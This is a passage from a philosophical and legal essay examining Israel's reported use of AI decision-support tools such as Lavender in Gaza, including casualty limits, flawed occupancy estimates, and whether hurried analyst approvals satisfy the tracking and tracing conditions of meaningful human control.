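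Eight months later, a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), confirmed much of this. It reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, on targets that now included the lowest-ranking fighters. Israeli protocols had four levels of permitted risk, at zero, five, ten and twenty civilian deaths, and the order made the highest level standard. The newspaper reviewed military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their contents, so the evidence for these limits is stronger than for most claims about the software.

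| Period | Reported limit for low-ranking militants |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars | None, according to Abraham's sources; Kingsley describes strikes in general as often zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more |
| From 7 October 2023 | 20 according to Kingsley; 15 or 20 according to Abraham's sources |
| After about a week | Five, then higher again, according to one of Abraham's sources |
| From 5 November 2023 | Ten without special permission, unless the militant posed an imminent threat to Israeli infantry, according to Kingsley |

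The drop to five appears only in Abraham's report, which attributes it to the officer called B. It may have applied to particular units, or B may have been remembering one of the lower levels in the protocol.

A second order, on the night of 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. At 20 for each strike, 25 strikes would have reached the limit. Officials told the newspaper that the order was a precaution to cap the number of attacks, while Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, said that officers might read it as a quota to reach. The army withdrew the order two days later. The proportionality rule contains no daily limit. Such a limit could stop a justified strike in the evening because of unrelated strikes that morning, and it does not measure whether any one strike was excessive.

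American practice was stricter, at least on paper. Peter Gersten, a general who helped run the air war against Islamic State, said an attack expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. He said the limit on expected civilian deaths was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander, and 30 when it was Osama bin Laden.

The two investigations differ on how the Israeli army used its number. In Kingsley's account, it set how much risk a mid-ranking officer had authority to accept without asking a superior, and a team of officers, often with a lawyer, was still meant to analyse each plan. Abraham's sources said that in practice nobody weighed the value of killing a junior militant against the expected harm, and that the army applied the number regardless of the militant's rank, age or importance. One officer, A., said that "the principle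 of proportionality did not exist".

The IDF denies that officers treated a number as the whole proportionality assessment, which is the question that matters for tracking. It says its procedures require an assessment for each specific strike, "and not categorically", and it told Abraham that it does not attack when the expected harm would be excessive. In its reply to the New York Times, it acknowledged that the rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels and the way fighters hid among civilians, and said that its forces had consistently followed the law. In none of these replies did it deny setting numerical limits.

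### Why attacking people at home raises the expected harm

The limits mattered so much because the army was attacking men in their houses, where at night they had their families around them and neighbours on the other floors. A fighter at a rocket launcher in a field may have no civilians near him. A. gave the example of one operative in a house with ten civilians, usually women and children. Abraham cites United Nations figures showing that 6,120 of those killed in the first month came from 1,340 families, an average of between four and five deaths per family.

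Abraham's sources said that the army chose homes largely because surveillance could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house, which made men easiest to find there. This conflicts with the commander's task from the start, because the tracking software was most useful where, and often when, an attack would kill the most bystanders. Being easier to find at home is still a legitimate military reason to attack a man there. If he spends his days in a tunnel under a hospital, his house may be the least bad place to attack him, and the sources agreed with the army that Hamas fought from among civilians. But they also said that the army routinely bombed houses where no military activity was taking place. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. That denial does not rule out a policy of bombing many men at home, which the order Kingsley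 describes would have allowed.

According to three of the sources, the army attacked junior men only with unguided bombs, because guided ones were expensive and it did not want to waste them on unimportant people. If they are right, the low military value of these targets led officers to choose a cheaper weapon that tended to cause more civilian harm, even though the proportionality rule allows less harm when the military advantage is small.

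The IDF replies that most of its bombs were guided and that aircraft computers let pilots drop the others precisely. This defence is weaker than it seems, because a large bomb destroys a house even when it hits accurately. On 10 October 2023, a guided one-ton bomb killed Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, and flattened a three-storey building. His brother said it also killed 20 members of the family, including a two-month-old baby.

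The army had also attacked al-Najjar's home in 2014. Officers first telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. A warning protects the family but gives up much of the chance of killing the target, so the two strikes show a change in how commanders weighed the family's safety against killing him. The order of 7 October 2023 had made roof warnings optional, and officers said they rarely used them afterwards.

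### Estimating who is inside

A limit of 20 protects people only if the army knows roughly how many are in the building. Some officers checked carefully, breaking into a target's phone to hear who was with him or spending more than an hour tracing the phones of the building's other residents. But seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that intelligence officers routinely used a much simpler method.

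The army had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size. It compared phone and wi-fi use in each sector with the level before the war to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate:

people in the building = residents before the war × share of the sector's population remaining

Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* gives the example of a house in a half-empty neighbourhood, where the house normally holds ten people. The method estimates that five people are in the house.

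Every part of the calculation was unreliable. The population figures that Human Rights Watch found on an Israeli army website matched a ten-year-old census. Power cuts took phones offline even when their owners had not left. Signals near the edge of a sector could come from the next one. Eight officers said that hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. One official said that a November 2023 strike on a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad came seven hours after officers had last checked on him. He had left and survived, but the strike killed two women.

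The assumption that people spread out evenly causes a further problem that better phone data would not fix. In a sector with 100 houses and ten residents in each, for example, 80 per cent might leave and the remaining 200 crowd into ten houses for safety. The method would get the total right but estimate two people in every house, when 90 houses are empty and the other ten hold 20 people each. If the tracking software then reports that a wanted man has come home, his house is probably one of the occupied ones, and the commander should expect about 20 people there. But the estimate in the file is two, so the strike goes ahead under a limit of 15, although a correct estimate would have stopped it.

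Something like this happened to the Malaka family in Gaza City on 16 November 2023, although the army said it was aiming at a tunnel, not a person. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war, and dozens of relatives later moved in. The brothers said 52 people were inside when the bomb hit and at least 42 of them died. The neighbourhood was largely empty by then, so the formula would have given an estimate of only a handful of people in the house.

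An article in Just Security argues that relying on this method broke the duty to take feasible precautions, because Israel could put a drone over any building in Gaza within minutes. The article anticipates the reply that, in the chaos of the first weeks, a rough estimate was better than none. Both points have some force. A single look from a drone would not show how many people were asleep indoors, and watching a house long enough to count people going in and out takes hours that the army did not have for hundreds of targets a day. But the army chose that pace, and most of its junior targets were not about to do anything that required an immediate strike. After an Israeli strike in 2002 killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh and 14 bystanders, an Israeli commission concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the planners had put proper resources into examining the expected harm.

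The same article also makes a good case for statistics. During the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Spies had estimated 1,400, and German records later showed 245. The mathematicians wanted a total, and the phone data might likewise have given a fair estimate of how many people were left in northern Gaza, but a commander deciding on a strike needs to know how many people are in a particular house.

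The army could have tested the method by counting the dead after strikes and comparing the counts with the estimates, but eleven officers told Kingsley that it rarely tried to count them when it reviewed strikes. American special-operations officers began warning their Israeli counterparts about the method in November 2023, and Israeli air force analysts asked colleagues to use drones more, but little changed for at least several weeks.

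### Two targets under one limit

A hypothetical case shows what a limit on expected civilian deaths would miss even if the estimates were accurate. Suppose an army may approve strikes that it expects to kill up to 15 civilians. At ten in the evening, the software recommends striking two men, each at home in a block of flats where a bomb would probably kill 12 civilians.

The first man is directing an attack that will begin at midnight. He is giving orders by telephone, nobody else can take over in time, and the attack will probably kill many people in a nearby town. The second is a junior member of the same armed group. He has done nothing for it in a year but has not left, and we can assume the law still lets the army attack him.

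Both strikes fall under the limit, but a commander who reasons about proportionality has grounds to treat them differently. Killing the first man may save more people than the strike kills, and there is no other way to stop him before midnight. A reasonable commander could approve that strike, although some would refuse. The second man may never fight again, and it is hard to see how anyone could defend a strike on him.

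The timing of the strike increases the difference between them. By nine the next morning, most residents will be out fetching water and food, so the expected number of deaths falls to three.

| | Tonight at ten | Tomorrow at nine |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths, either man | 12 | 3 |
| Advantage of killing the man directing the attack | May prevent the attack | Much smaller, because the attack has happened |
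| Advantage of killing the inactive member | Small | Equally small |
| Under the limit of 15? | Both | Both |

By waiting, the army would lose most of the military advantage of killing the first man, so the commander has to decide tonight. With the second man, the army would lose almost nothing by waiting and would spare nine people. Bombing him tonight would therefore breach the duty to take precautions, even if a commander somehow thought that 12 deaths were not excessive.

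The test is to change one fact and keep the rest fixed. If the first man calls off his attack at half past ten, the advantage of striking him collapses, but the limit gives the same answer. If the second strike moves from night to morning, nine fewer people are likely to die, and the answer again stays the same. The limit depends on only one of the two quantities the commander has to weigh, expected deaths, and its answer changes only when that number crosses 15. A pipeline that relied on the limit alone would track neither the advantage of the strike nor the commander's opinion of it, although it might follow the intentions of whoever set the limit.

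Appealing to the whole campaign helps to defend the second strike only if the military advantage grows faster than the number of strikes. Several states declared, when they ratified Additional Protocol I, that the advantage should be judged from the attack as a whole and not from its isolated parts. A defender could therefore argue that killing one inactive member achieves little but killing a thousand could destroy the organisation. A thousand such strikes would also be expected to kill 12,000 civilians, so if the advantage grows only in proportion, the comparison is unchanged. The advantage could grow faster if, for example, a battalion falls apart after losing a third of its men. This may happen with active fighters in one unit, but it is much less plausible for men who had already stopped fighting.

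### Limits as a ceiling

Armies that use such limits can reply that nobody intends them to be used as the example suggests. A limit stops junior officers from approving the worst strikes, but the commander must still judge each strike that falls below it. On this view, a competent officer would reject the second strike at that stage, after asking what it was for.

Ceilings can also restrain people when their judgement is poor. Five senior officers described the mood after 7 October to Kingsley with the same Hebrew slang phrase, which means attacking without restraint. In that mood, a fixed number may protect civilians better than an appeal to conscience. B.'s account supports this. He said that when the limit fell to five, it became really difficult to attack, because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. Limits can also vary by target. Israeli limits reportedly rose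 with the target's rank, which is a rough allowance for military value, and strikes expected to kill more than 100 people needed approval from senior generals or sometimes politicians.

Better estimates could also help, because a commander who knows that 52 people are in a house can reason about proportionality better than one who guesses. The military credits its tools with reducing civilian casualties. RUSI's analyst accepted that AI could refine targeting but thought the evidence from Gaza pointed to speed more than accuracy. The occupancy method supports that view, since its main advantage was that officers could use it quickly.

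The defence correctly describes how a limit could work, but whether it describes Gaza depends on how commanders decided on strikes that fell within the limit. If they had already been refusing to kill ten or fifteen civilians for one junior militant, cutting the limit to five would have changed little. B., who was one officer in one operations room, remembered the cut as a serious obstacle, which suggests that his unit had been relying on the limit to decide which strikes were acceptable.

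### Whether the tools turn judgement into computation

Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University and co-author of the analysis of Minab discussed earlier, thinks that the casualty ceiling tends to replace the proportionality assessment. She accepts that decision-support systems can sometimes help to protect civilians, but worries that they continue a longer trend in which armies replace hard judgements with numbers. Armies first introduced casualty limits, and software now supplies an estimate of harm for every target, in large quantities and at great speed. A commander who has a limit and an estimate can get an answer by subtracting one from the other. Dorsey argues that weighing lives against advantage is meant to be difficult, given what is at stake, so a tool that makes the decision feel easy has removed part of the judgement.

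She describes several ways this could happen to a conscientious officer. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. A commander who reads that five civilians are in a building, then learns that another family has moved in, may raise the figure to seven when he should have raised it to fifteen. Another is cognitive offloading, in which people assume the system has already considered what they would otherwise have thought about. Officers who seldom make the judgement themselves may eventually lose the ability to make it. Automation bias adds to these effects.

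These mechanisms are plausible, and psychologists have found them in other kinds of work. But Dorsey reports no measurements of them among commanders making proportionality decisions, and she relies mainly on the press accounts for what happened in Gaza. Part of her case is also out of date. She wrote in 2025 that algorithmic systems could not handle ambiguity or take part in moral deliberation. Current language models can write out the considerations for and against a particular strike, along with questions such as what the army would lose by waiting. A tool designed to do that might prompt a commander to think about what a score leaves out. It might also produce such a fluent assessment that the commander signs it without reading it, which would make the offloading Dorsey fears more complete than it is with a bare number.

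She also has to separate the software from the policy. The Americans used casualty limits before the current generation of AI, and officers could apply a limit of 20 to a handwritten list. The software increased the number of cases. An officer with three targets a week has time to ask what each death would achieve. B. said that he handled dozens of names a day, and Abraham's sources said that the army valued the fixed limit partly because it saved time. The limit let officers use recommendations in bulk, and that volume made it harder to work without one.

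Records of decisions could settle much of the dispute. If commanders weigh each case, the share of strikes they approve should fall as the expected harm rises, well before it reaches the limit. If the limit decides, the share should stay high and then drop sharply. The following invented figures show the two patterns for 100 recommendations at each level of harm, all against junior members, under a limit of 20:

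| Expected civilian deaths | Approved if the limit decides | Approved if commanders weigh each case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 90 |
| 10 | 95 | 35 |
| 18 | 95 | 5 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |

A second comparison would hold the expected harm constant, at ten deaths for example, and vary the kind of target. Commanders who reason about proportionality should approve more strikes against people directing attacks than against inactive members. They should also postpone more of the strikes that can wait. An investigator would need the recommendations that staff dropped before they reached a commander, since analysts may have already done the weighing. The investigator would also need the original estimates, in case somebody adjusted them to fit under the limit.

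Changes in policy offer another test. On 5 November 2023 the limit on expected civilian deaths for most low-ranking militants fell from 20 to ten. If commanders had been weighing each case, October's records should show few strikes expected to kill between 11 and 20 civilians for one such man. Airwars counted 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people that month, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. That count doesn't answer the question, because it includes strikes on senior commanders and military sites and measures actual deaths rather than the deaths officers expected.

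To test whether the software itself changes officers' judgement, which records would not show, an army could give experienced officers a set of imaginary strikes and vary what appears on the screen. Some would see only the intelligence, others would also see an estimate of harm, and a third group would see the estimate next to a limit. If Dorsey is right, officers in the third group should pay less attention to differences in military advantage and adjust too little when new information contradicts the estimate. If the defenders of limits are right, accurate estimates should make officers' decisions more consistent without making them less sensitive to the purpose of each attack.

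## Whose reasons a targeting system should track

Such records might show that a casualty limit had decided nearly every strike, as the generals who set it had wanted. In a hypothetical army, the chief of staff wants 300 strikes a day and accepts up to 20 civilian deaths to kill any member of the enemy force, however junior. His staff lower the software's cut-off until it lists enough names, analysts clear them quickly, and the strikes go ahead at the rate he asked for. Bakeries come off the target list when he decides to spare them, and the strikes on crowded houses stop when he cuts the casualty limit to five during a diplomatic visit.

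Whether this pipeline satisfies the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. It responds closely to changes in the chief of staff's reasons, but not to changes in what a strike would achieve. If half the men on the list gave up fighting last year, the military still bombs their houses, because the chief of staff never asked anyone to take that into account.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a targeting system should track. They think the answer depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances of each case. A system need not always track its operator's reasons if it sufficiently tracks those of other people in the chain, such as designers, legislators or policy-makers. Their verdict on the commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack suggests that the chief of staff's pipeline passes the tracking test. Yet they fault autonomous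 weapons for being unable to follow the reasoning that international law requires, including proportionality, and the pipeline fails by that standard. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) still lists whose reasons should count as a question that the framework does not answer.

### Reasons that move people and reasons that ought to

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the tracking condition could refer to either of two kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is what a person acts on, which philosophers often describe as a belief combined with a desire. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

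People can be wrong about the facts, as Alida was, or fail to see that a fact matters. An officer who bombs a house because he wrongly believes a fighter lives there has made a factual mistake, which better data could correct. Better data would not correct an officer who knows that ten neighbours will die and does not regard that as a reason to hesitate.

Veluwenkamp finds that other writers on tracking usually have motivating reasons in mind, such as a driver's intentions and plans. He thinks this is an error, because the tracking condition gets its plausibility from theories of personal responsibility, which are about good reasons. A drug addict who craves a drug and believes it will satisfy her has a motivating reason to take it, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, addicts and people under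 hypnosis would have it.

On this reading the chief of staff's pipeline seems to fail, but the argument supports only a weaker conclusion. The addict cannot respond to good reasons, whereas the chief of staff can but doesn't. Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control does not require a process to reach the right answer every time, because if it did, nobody could be responsible for a wrong choice. If tracking required every strike to be justified, a deliberate massacre would count as outside human control, and the general who ordered it could use that as an excuse.

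On a more plausible version, control depends on whether a good reason could have changed the outcome if somebody had taken it seriously. The chief of staff cut the limit when diplomats were watching, so he could have cut it for the sake of the families. He is therefore in control and to blame. If the strikes instead ran on a schedule that nobody could interrupt, the pipeline would be out of control even while it carried out his original wishes.

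Another difficulty is that many normative reasons belong to nobody in particular. If I have a reason to visit my mother because she is my mother, that reason is "agent-relative". If the reason is that a visit would create happiness, it is "agent-neutral" and applies to anyone who could create as much happiness. Classical utilitarianism treats all moral reasons as agent-neutral. On that view, the fact that 12 people will die in a house is equally a reason for the analyst, the commander and the software engineer. A pipeline that responds to this fact is tracking everyone's reason, so we cannot tell from its tracking who is in control. Veluwenkamp imagines a system that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. Its goal is admirable, but if it kills somebody unjustly, we cannot tell from the goal whom to hold responsible.

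Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses for defenders of the framework. They can deny that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting a popular family of moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, and look for a new justification. Or they can stop using the tracking condition to assign responsibility and use the tracing condition instead. He prefers this last option. It suits targeting because whether strikes respond to what matters is a separate question from who must answer for them.

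### Ordering reasons by their distance from the strike

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. When a car steers right, the closest reason is the driver's intention to steer right. More distant reasons include the plan to go home, the wish to be rested for work, and the general aim of doing well in a career. Social norms and laws are more distant still, and shape behaviour only through simpler, closer reasons. The ranking depends only on the reasons' relative positions, so a long delay between an order and its effect does not change it.

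Applied to a strike, the scale looks roughly like this:

| | Typical reason | Distance from the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Confirm this man's address | Closest |
| Commander | Stop tonight's attack, or weaken a battalion this month | Fairly close |
| Government | Destroy the armed group and keep its own soldiers alive | Far |
| Law | Do not attack civilians or cause them excessive harm | Farthest |
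| Civilians at risk | Stay alive | No separate place |

The civilians have no separate place because they control nothing in the pipeline. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a similar case, in which a driver passes an accident and doesn't want to stop, but his car pulls over because it gives priority to the legal duty to help. The victims' interests affect the car only because lawmakers turned them into a duty. People in a targeted house also depend mainly on the law, but proportionality is much vaguer than a duty to stop and help. If commanders interpret "excessive" civilian harm loosely, the residents' interest in staying alive may have little effect on the strike.

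Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate their scale with a simple scheme in which the system acts on the closest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. Under this scheme, the law overrides the chief of staff's plans wherever the two conflict, so a pipeline that carries out his unlawful strikes does not track the right reasons.

The scheme can also produce an unattractive result. Suppose a captain wants to call off a lawful strike because a family is at home, while her government wants every strike the law allows. The scheme ranks her reason below the government's because hers is closer to the strike, so the strike would go ahead. But distance from the action is not the same as moral importance, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that close and distant reasons can each be either motivating or normative. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that other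 schemes could give individual users more weight, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

### The verdicts and their costs

The main readings of the tracking condition give different verdicts on the chief of staff's pipeline:

| The pipeline must respond to | Verdict | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons its commanders actually have | Passes | Control gives civilians no protection |
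| Good reasons, correctly, every time | Fails if the strikes are unjustified | A deliberate atrocity counts as uncontrolled |
| Good reasons, if the people in charge choose to heed them | Passes, because he could have heeded them | Control is compatible with serious wrongdoing |
| The most distant norms first, especially the law | Fails where the strikes are unlawful | The law is vague, and policy can override an officer's mercy |

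Kozlovski raises another problem for any reading on which systems follow only good reasons. A self-driving car should probably refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. It is less clear that the car should refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino with his child's college fund, although the trip is a terrible idea. Armies would face a similar problem if a contractor built software that withheld lawful targets the contractor's engineers considered unwise, because the engineers would be making decisions that the state had given to officers.

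One remedy is to limit the moral questions that the system has to handle. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose that designers define where a system ought to operate as well as where it can. An army could, for example, bar its software from recommending attacks on family homes at night, even if it is able to. But they accept that the boundaries will stay unclear where people disagree.

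A targeting pipeline tracks reasons in a weak sense if it responds to the reasons its commanders actually have, and in a strong sense if it also responds to the reasons that ought to govern an attack, including those behind the law. The chief of staff's pipeline tracks only in the weak sense. An army that claims control over its targeting software may be claiming only weak tracking, but campaigners who demand human control to protect civilians need strong tracking.

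### When good reasons allow more than one answer

The strong sense is harder to apply when the reasons that ought to govern an attack do not favour one decision. Kozlovski's 2025 paper calls this "reasons underdetermination", meaning that the reasons make neither option better but do not make the two equally good either. An example from the philosopher Joseph Raz is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, yet it seems wrong to call them equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, and for most people it would not.

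There is no unit of justice, but an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair quotas. The lack of a unit therefore does not by itself make proportionality hard to judge. As with justice, the difficulty lies in the cases between the clear ones.

Suppose an armed group assembles rockets in the basement of a block of flats. A strike would stop production for about two weeks and probably kill six civilians. Two experienced commanders read the same accurate file. One approves the strike because the rockets have been killing people in a nearby town. The other refuses because, in her view, two weeks' relief does not justify six deaths. One of them could be mistaken, so their disagreement does not prove that the reasons permit both decisions. But if neither has overlooked a fact or misunderstood the law, the reasons may well permit both.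 Lowering the estimate from six deaths to five would settle the matter if the two options were exactly balanced, but here it probably wouldn't.

In that case, good reasons cannot require the same recommendation for both commanders. Given the same file and the same law, the pipeline should lead to a strike under one and to no strike under the other.

Kozlovski argues that the existing proposals do not solve this, because normative reasons are often what leave a choice open, and hard choices remain inside any moral boundary that designers draw. Kozlovski also objects that the scale of distances would need a common unit for comparing reasons. This seems too strong, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scheme only needs to put reasons in order. But the scheme still fails in the workshop case. Proportionality is a single rule that requires weighing the military advantage against the deaths, and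 ranking rules by distance does not help anyone do that.

### What a ranked list conceals

A developer could hide the difficulty by giving each target a score:

score = A − w × H

A and H are again the anticipated advantage, now on a scale that the developer has made up, and the expected civilian deaths. The new term, w, is the number of points a target loses for each death. The following figures are invented:

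| Target | A | H | Score if w = 4 | Score if w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket workshop under flats | 60 | 6 | 36 | 12 |
| Launcher crew near a farmhouse | 30 | 1 | 26 | 22 |

The workshop ranks first if w is below 6, and the launcher crew if it is above 6. A commander who sees only the finished list doesn't know that somebody chose w, or that an equally reasonable choice would have reversed the order. The list also compares targets with one another, whereas the law requires a separate judgement about each attack, so even the top-ranked target may be one that nobody should strike.

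A single recommendation shows none of the alternatives, and a short explanation may not reveal them either. Kozlovski imagines a meal-planning program that recommends a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess". That is a reason to choose the banana, but it does not explain why creaminess should outweigh the pear's sweetness. "The site produces rockets" is an equally incomplete explanation for bombing the workshop. In a more serious example, a program recommends giving an organ to one patient when there are also good reasons to give it to another. The doctor cannot justify the decision without knowing what trade-offs the designers built into the program.

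Defenders of the framework could respond by choosing one acceptable interpretation of the vague standard and applying it everywhere. A civilian-casualty limit does something like this for "excessive". The limit makes decisions in close cases consistent, but the exact number is partly arbitrary, and officers may also apply it to cases that aren't close, such as a strike on a man who stopped fighting long ago.

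The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Kozlovski discusses, offers a different solution: when existing reasons don't settle a choice, people can create a new reason for one option by committing themselves to it. For example, a commander might commit herself to sparing civilians in close cases and accept that some workshops will keep running. She can do this only if she knows the choice is open, which a bare recommendation may not show.

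Software could also give no recommendation in such cases. This would be honest, but if close cases are common, as Kozlovski believes, officers would often get none.

Perhaps the best reply is that tracking does not require a single correct output. The pipeline would have to exclude strikes that no reasonable commander could approve and follow the actual commander's judgement about the rest. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) argues similarly that tracking human reasons suits ambiguous traffic situations better than rigid ethical rules do. In targeting, however, someone still has to decide which strikes no reasonable commander could approve, and a chief of staff who wants 300 strikes a day will exclude very few.

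### Policy and software in Gaza

Several experts believe that something like the chief of staff's case happened in Gaza. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* (April 2024), they attribute the destruction to human decisions. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, called the technology problematic but stressed that people decide how to use it. The technology reporter Brian Merchant said that the AI was not itself the problem but gave armies a rationale for violence they already wanted to commit. *The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, similarly describes the bombing as designed to shock civilians, with algorithms speeding up the supply of targets.

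These commentators had no inside knowledge, but the reported orders support their view. The military leadership loosened its casualty limits on the first day of the war, before anyone had adopted Lavender's list wholesale. Early in the war the army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said the emphasis was "on what causes maximum damage". Even the hurried checking was partly due to policy, because the army could have changed the analysts' workload. RUSI attributes the hurried checking to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tired analysts.

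The main evidence that software also mattered is the NZ Herald's account of the Gospel refilling the target bank. Without those new targets, the same policy might have produced fewer strikes. Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg, a lecturer at King's College London, told +972 Magazine that he was struck by how much autonomy the army had given the technology. But giving software autonomy is also a human decision. The two explanations are compatible, since leaders can want more bombing than they could sustain without the software. The available evidence is stronger that policy set the aims and the permitted harm than that software made little difference.

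If policy drove the bombing, the pipeline may have tracked military leaders' reasons fairly well in the weak sense. The officers said that units lowered Lavender's threshold when they needed more targets, and that attacks became difficult when the casualty limit briefly fell to five. The strikes could still have been wrong, and many of them unlawful, although the Israeli military maintains that it followed the law. Blaming the algorithm would be a mistake if the strikes reflected what the people in charge wanted.

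Some deaths, such as those of the Malaka family, do not fit this description. The army's formula would have treated their crowded house as nearly empty, so the pipeline failed even in the weak sense if the leaders were serious about their limits. If the leaders knew how poor the estimates were and did not care, the pipeline produced results they were willing to accept. Better estimates might have saved the Malakas, but not families whose deaths fell within the limits, because the policy already allowed those strikes.

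## Whether an analyst's approval under volume pressure satisfies tracing

A targeting pipeline can produce the strikes its leaders want and still fail the tracing condition if nobody involved both understood the system and felt responsible for it. The analyst is the obvious person to meet the condition, since they see each recommendation before a commander does. Armies also cite the analyst's check to show that people remain in charge.

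### How analysts reportedly checked names

One of Abraham's sources normally spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the person Lavender had marked was male. The officer called B. said a human needed only "a few seconds" for this, according to Common Dreams, an American news site that summarised the investigation. His unit checked the machine's output for errors at first, but at some point it began relying on the automatic system. Before a strike, other officers also had to find the man and estimate how many people were with him.

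The officers also said pressure to find more targets had led some of them to lower Lavender's threshold or add names to the tracking software in bulk. In his 2021 book on "target machines", Yossi Sariel had already called human staff a "bottleneck" and complained that they could not produce enough targets per day, however many people an army assigned to the work.

The military describes this step differently, saying in a reply quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* that its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, describe the software's output as very preliminary. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine it in a "target room", and Mimran adds that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject a target and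 send it back.

Christopher Elliott, a war-crimes researcher who compared the two accounts for Opinio Juris, noticed that the army had not explicitly denied the 20-second check. To test whether careful review was possible, he used the air force's own figure of 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran had estimated that the command responsible for Gaza had at most 50 lawyers, so Elliott guessed that about ten were reviewing targets at any moment. He found it implausible that so few could keep up.

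Ten lawyers working without a break would have had about 17 minutes for each target. That is tight, but about fifty times as long as 20 seconds, and some of those targets had probably been reviewed before the war. In a comment below the article, a former American military lawyer named Cox objected that not every file needs a lawyer. He also recalled several times when his questions had stopped a strike that would have killed civilians. This supports Elliott's underlying worry, because it suggests that a careful reader finds mistakes everyone else has missed.

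### What a 20-second check can catch

At its peak, Lavender had reportedly marked 37,000 people. The table shows how long checking all of them would take at different speeds. Three minutes and five hours are the shortest and longest reviews that the Washington Post's sources described. The team of 100 analysts is hypothetical, though the army's targeting directorate reportedly had hundreds of staff.

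| Time per name | Hours for 37,000 names | Eight-hour shifts for a team of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | About a quarter of one |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 2.3 |
| 20 minutes | 12,300 | 15 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 231 |

An Israeli intelligence source told the news site Middle East Eye that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". That is clearly right for a five-hour review but less convincing for a 20-minute one, especially since strikes could begin before the whole list had been reviewed. In the first five weeks, the air force hit a little over 400 targets of all kinds a day. Reviewing 400 targets for 20 minutes each would take 133 hours, a day's work for 17 people.

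The checks would have taken more time than this calculation shows, because analysts would also have reviewed names they rejected. Few people have the necessary training and Arabic, and 20 minutes is useful only if the file contains something to read. But the calculation suggests that the short check was at least partly a choice.

Checking the target's sex removed very few mistakes, because a man listed in error, such as a clerk, would still pass. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 entries were wrong, the rate the army reportedly found in a sample early in the war, the list contained 3,700 errors. If 5 per cent of the people listed in error were women (an invented figure), the check would remove 185 of them. That would leave 3,515 errors among 36,815 names, so the error rate would fall only from 10 to about 9.5 per cent. Even if a fifth of the errors were women, it would fall only to about 8.2 per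 cent.

Such a check might even do harm, because whoever handles the name next sees that an analyst has approved it and may look less closely.

### The argument that hurried approval fails tracing

An army could accept that the check was poor and still say that the analysts were responsible for it. The opposing argument is that people who work in this way cannot be the ones to whom the outcome traces. Kozlovski's 2024 essay on Lavender makes the case most directly. With its steps spelled out, and put in the terms of the tracing condition, it runs like this:

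1. An outcome traces to an analyst only if the analyst understands the system and can act on their responsibility for what it does.
2. This takes time, access to the underlying evidence and real freedom to refuse.
3. Analysts who approved names in 20 seconds, under instructions to adopt the list, had none of these.
4. Their approval therefore does not satisfy tracing.

Kozlovski concludes that rubber-stamping and the software's opacity together made the humans in the loop "virtually irrelevant". The essay also rejects the common claim that such a system does the work of thousands of analysts, because it produces many more names without applying the judgement a good analyst would apply to each one.

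Kozlovski doesn't vouch for Abraham's reporting, but writes in the essay that even if the army's denials are accurate, the story is a frightening picture of how armed forces might soon use such tools. Kozlovski has since announced a book chapter on human control over military decision-support systems in general.

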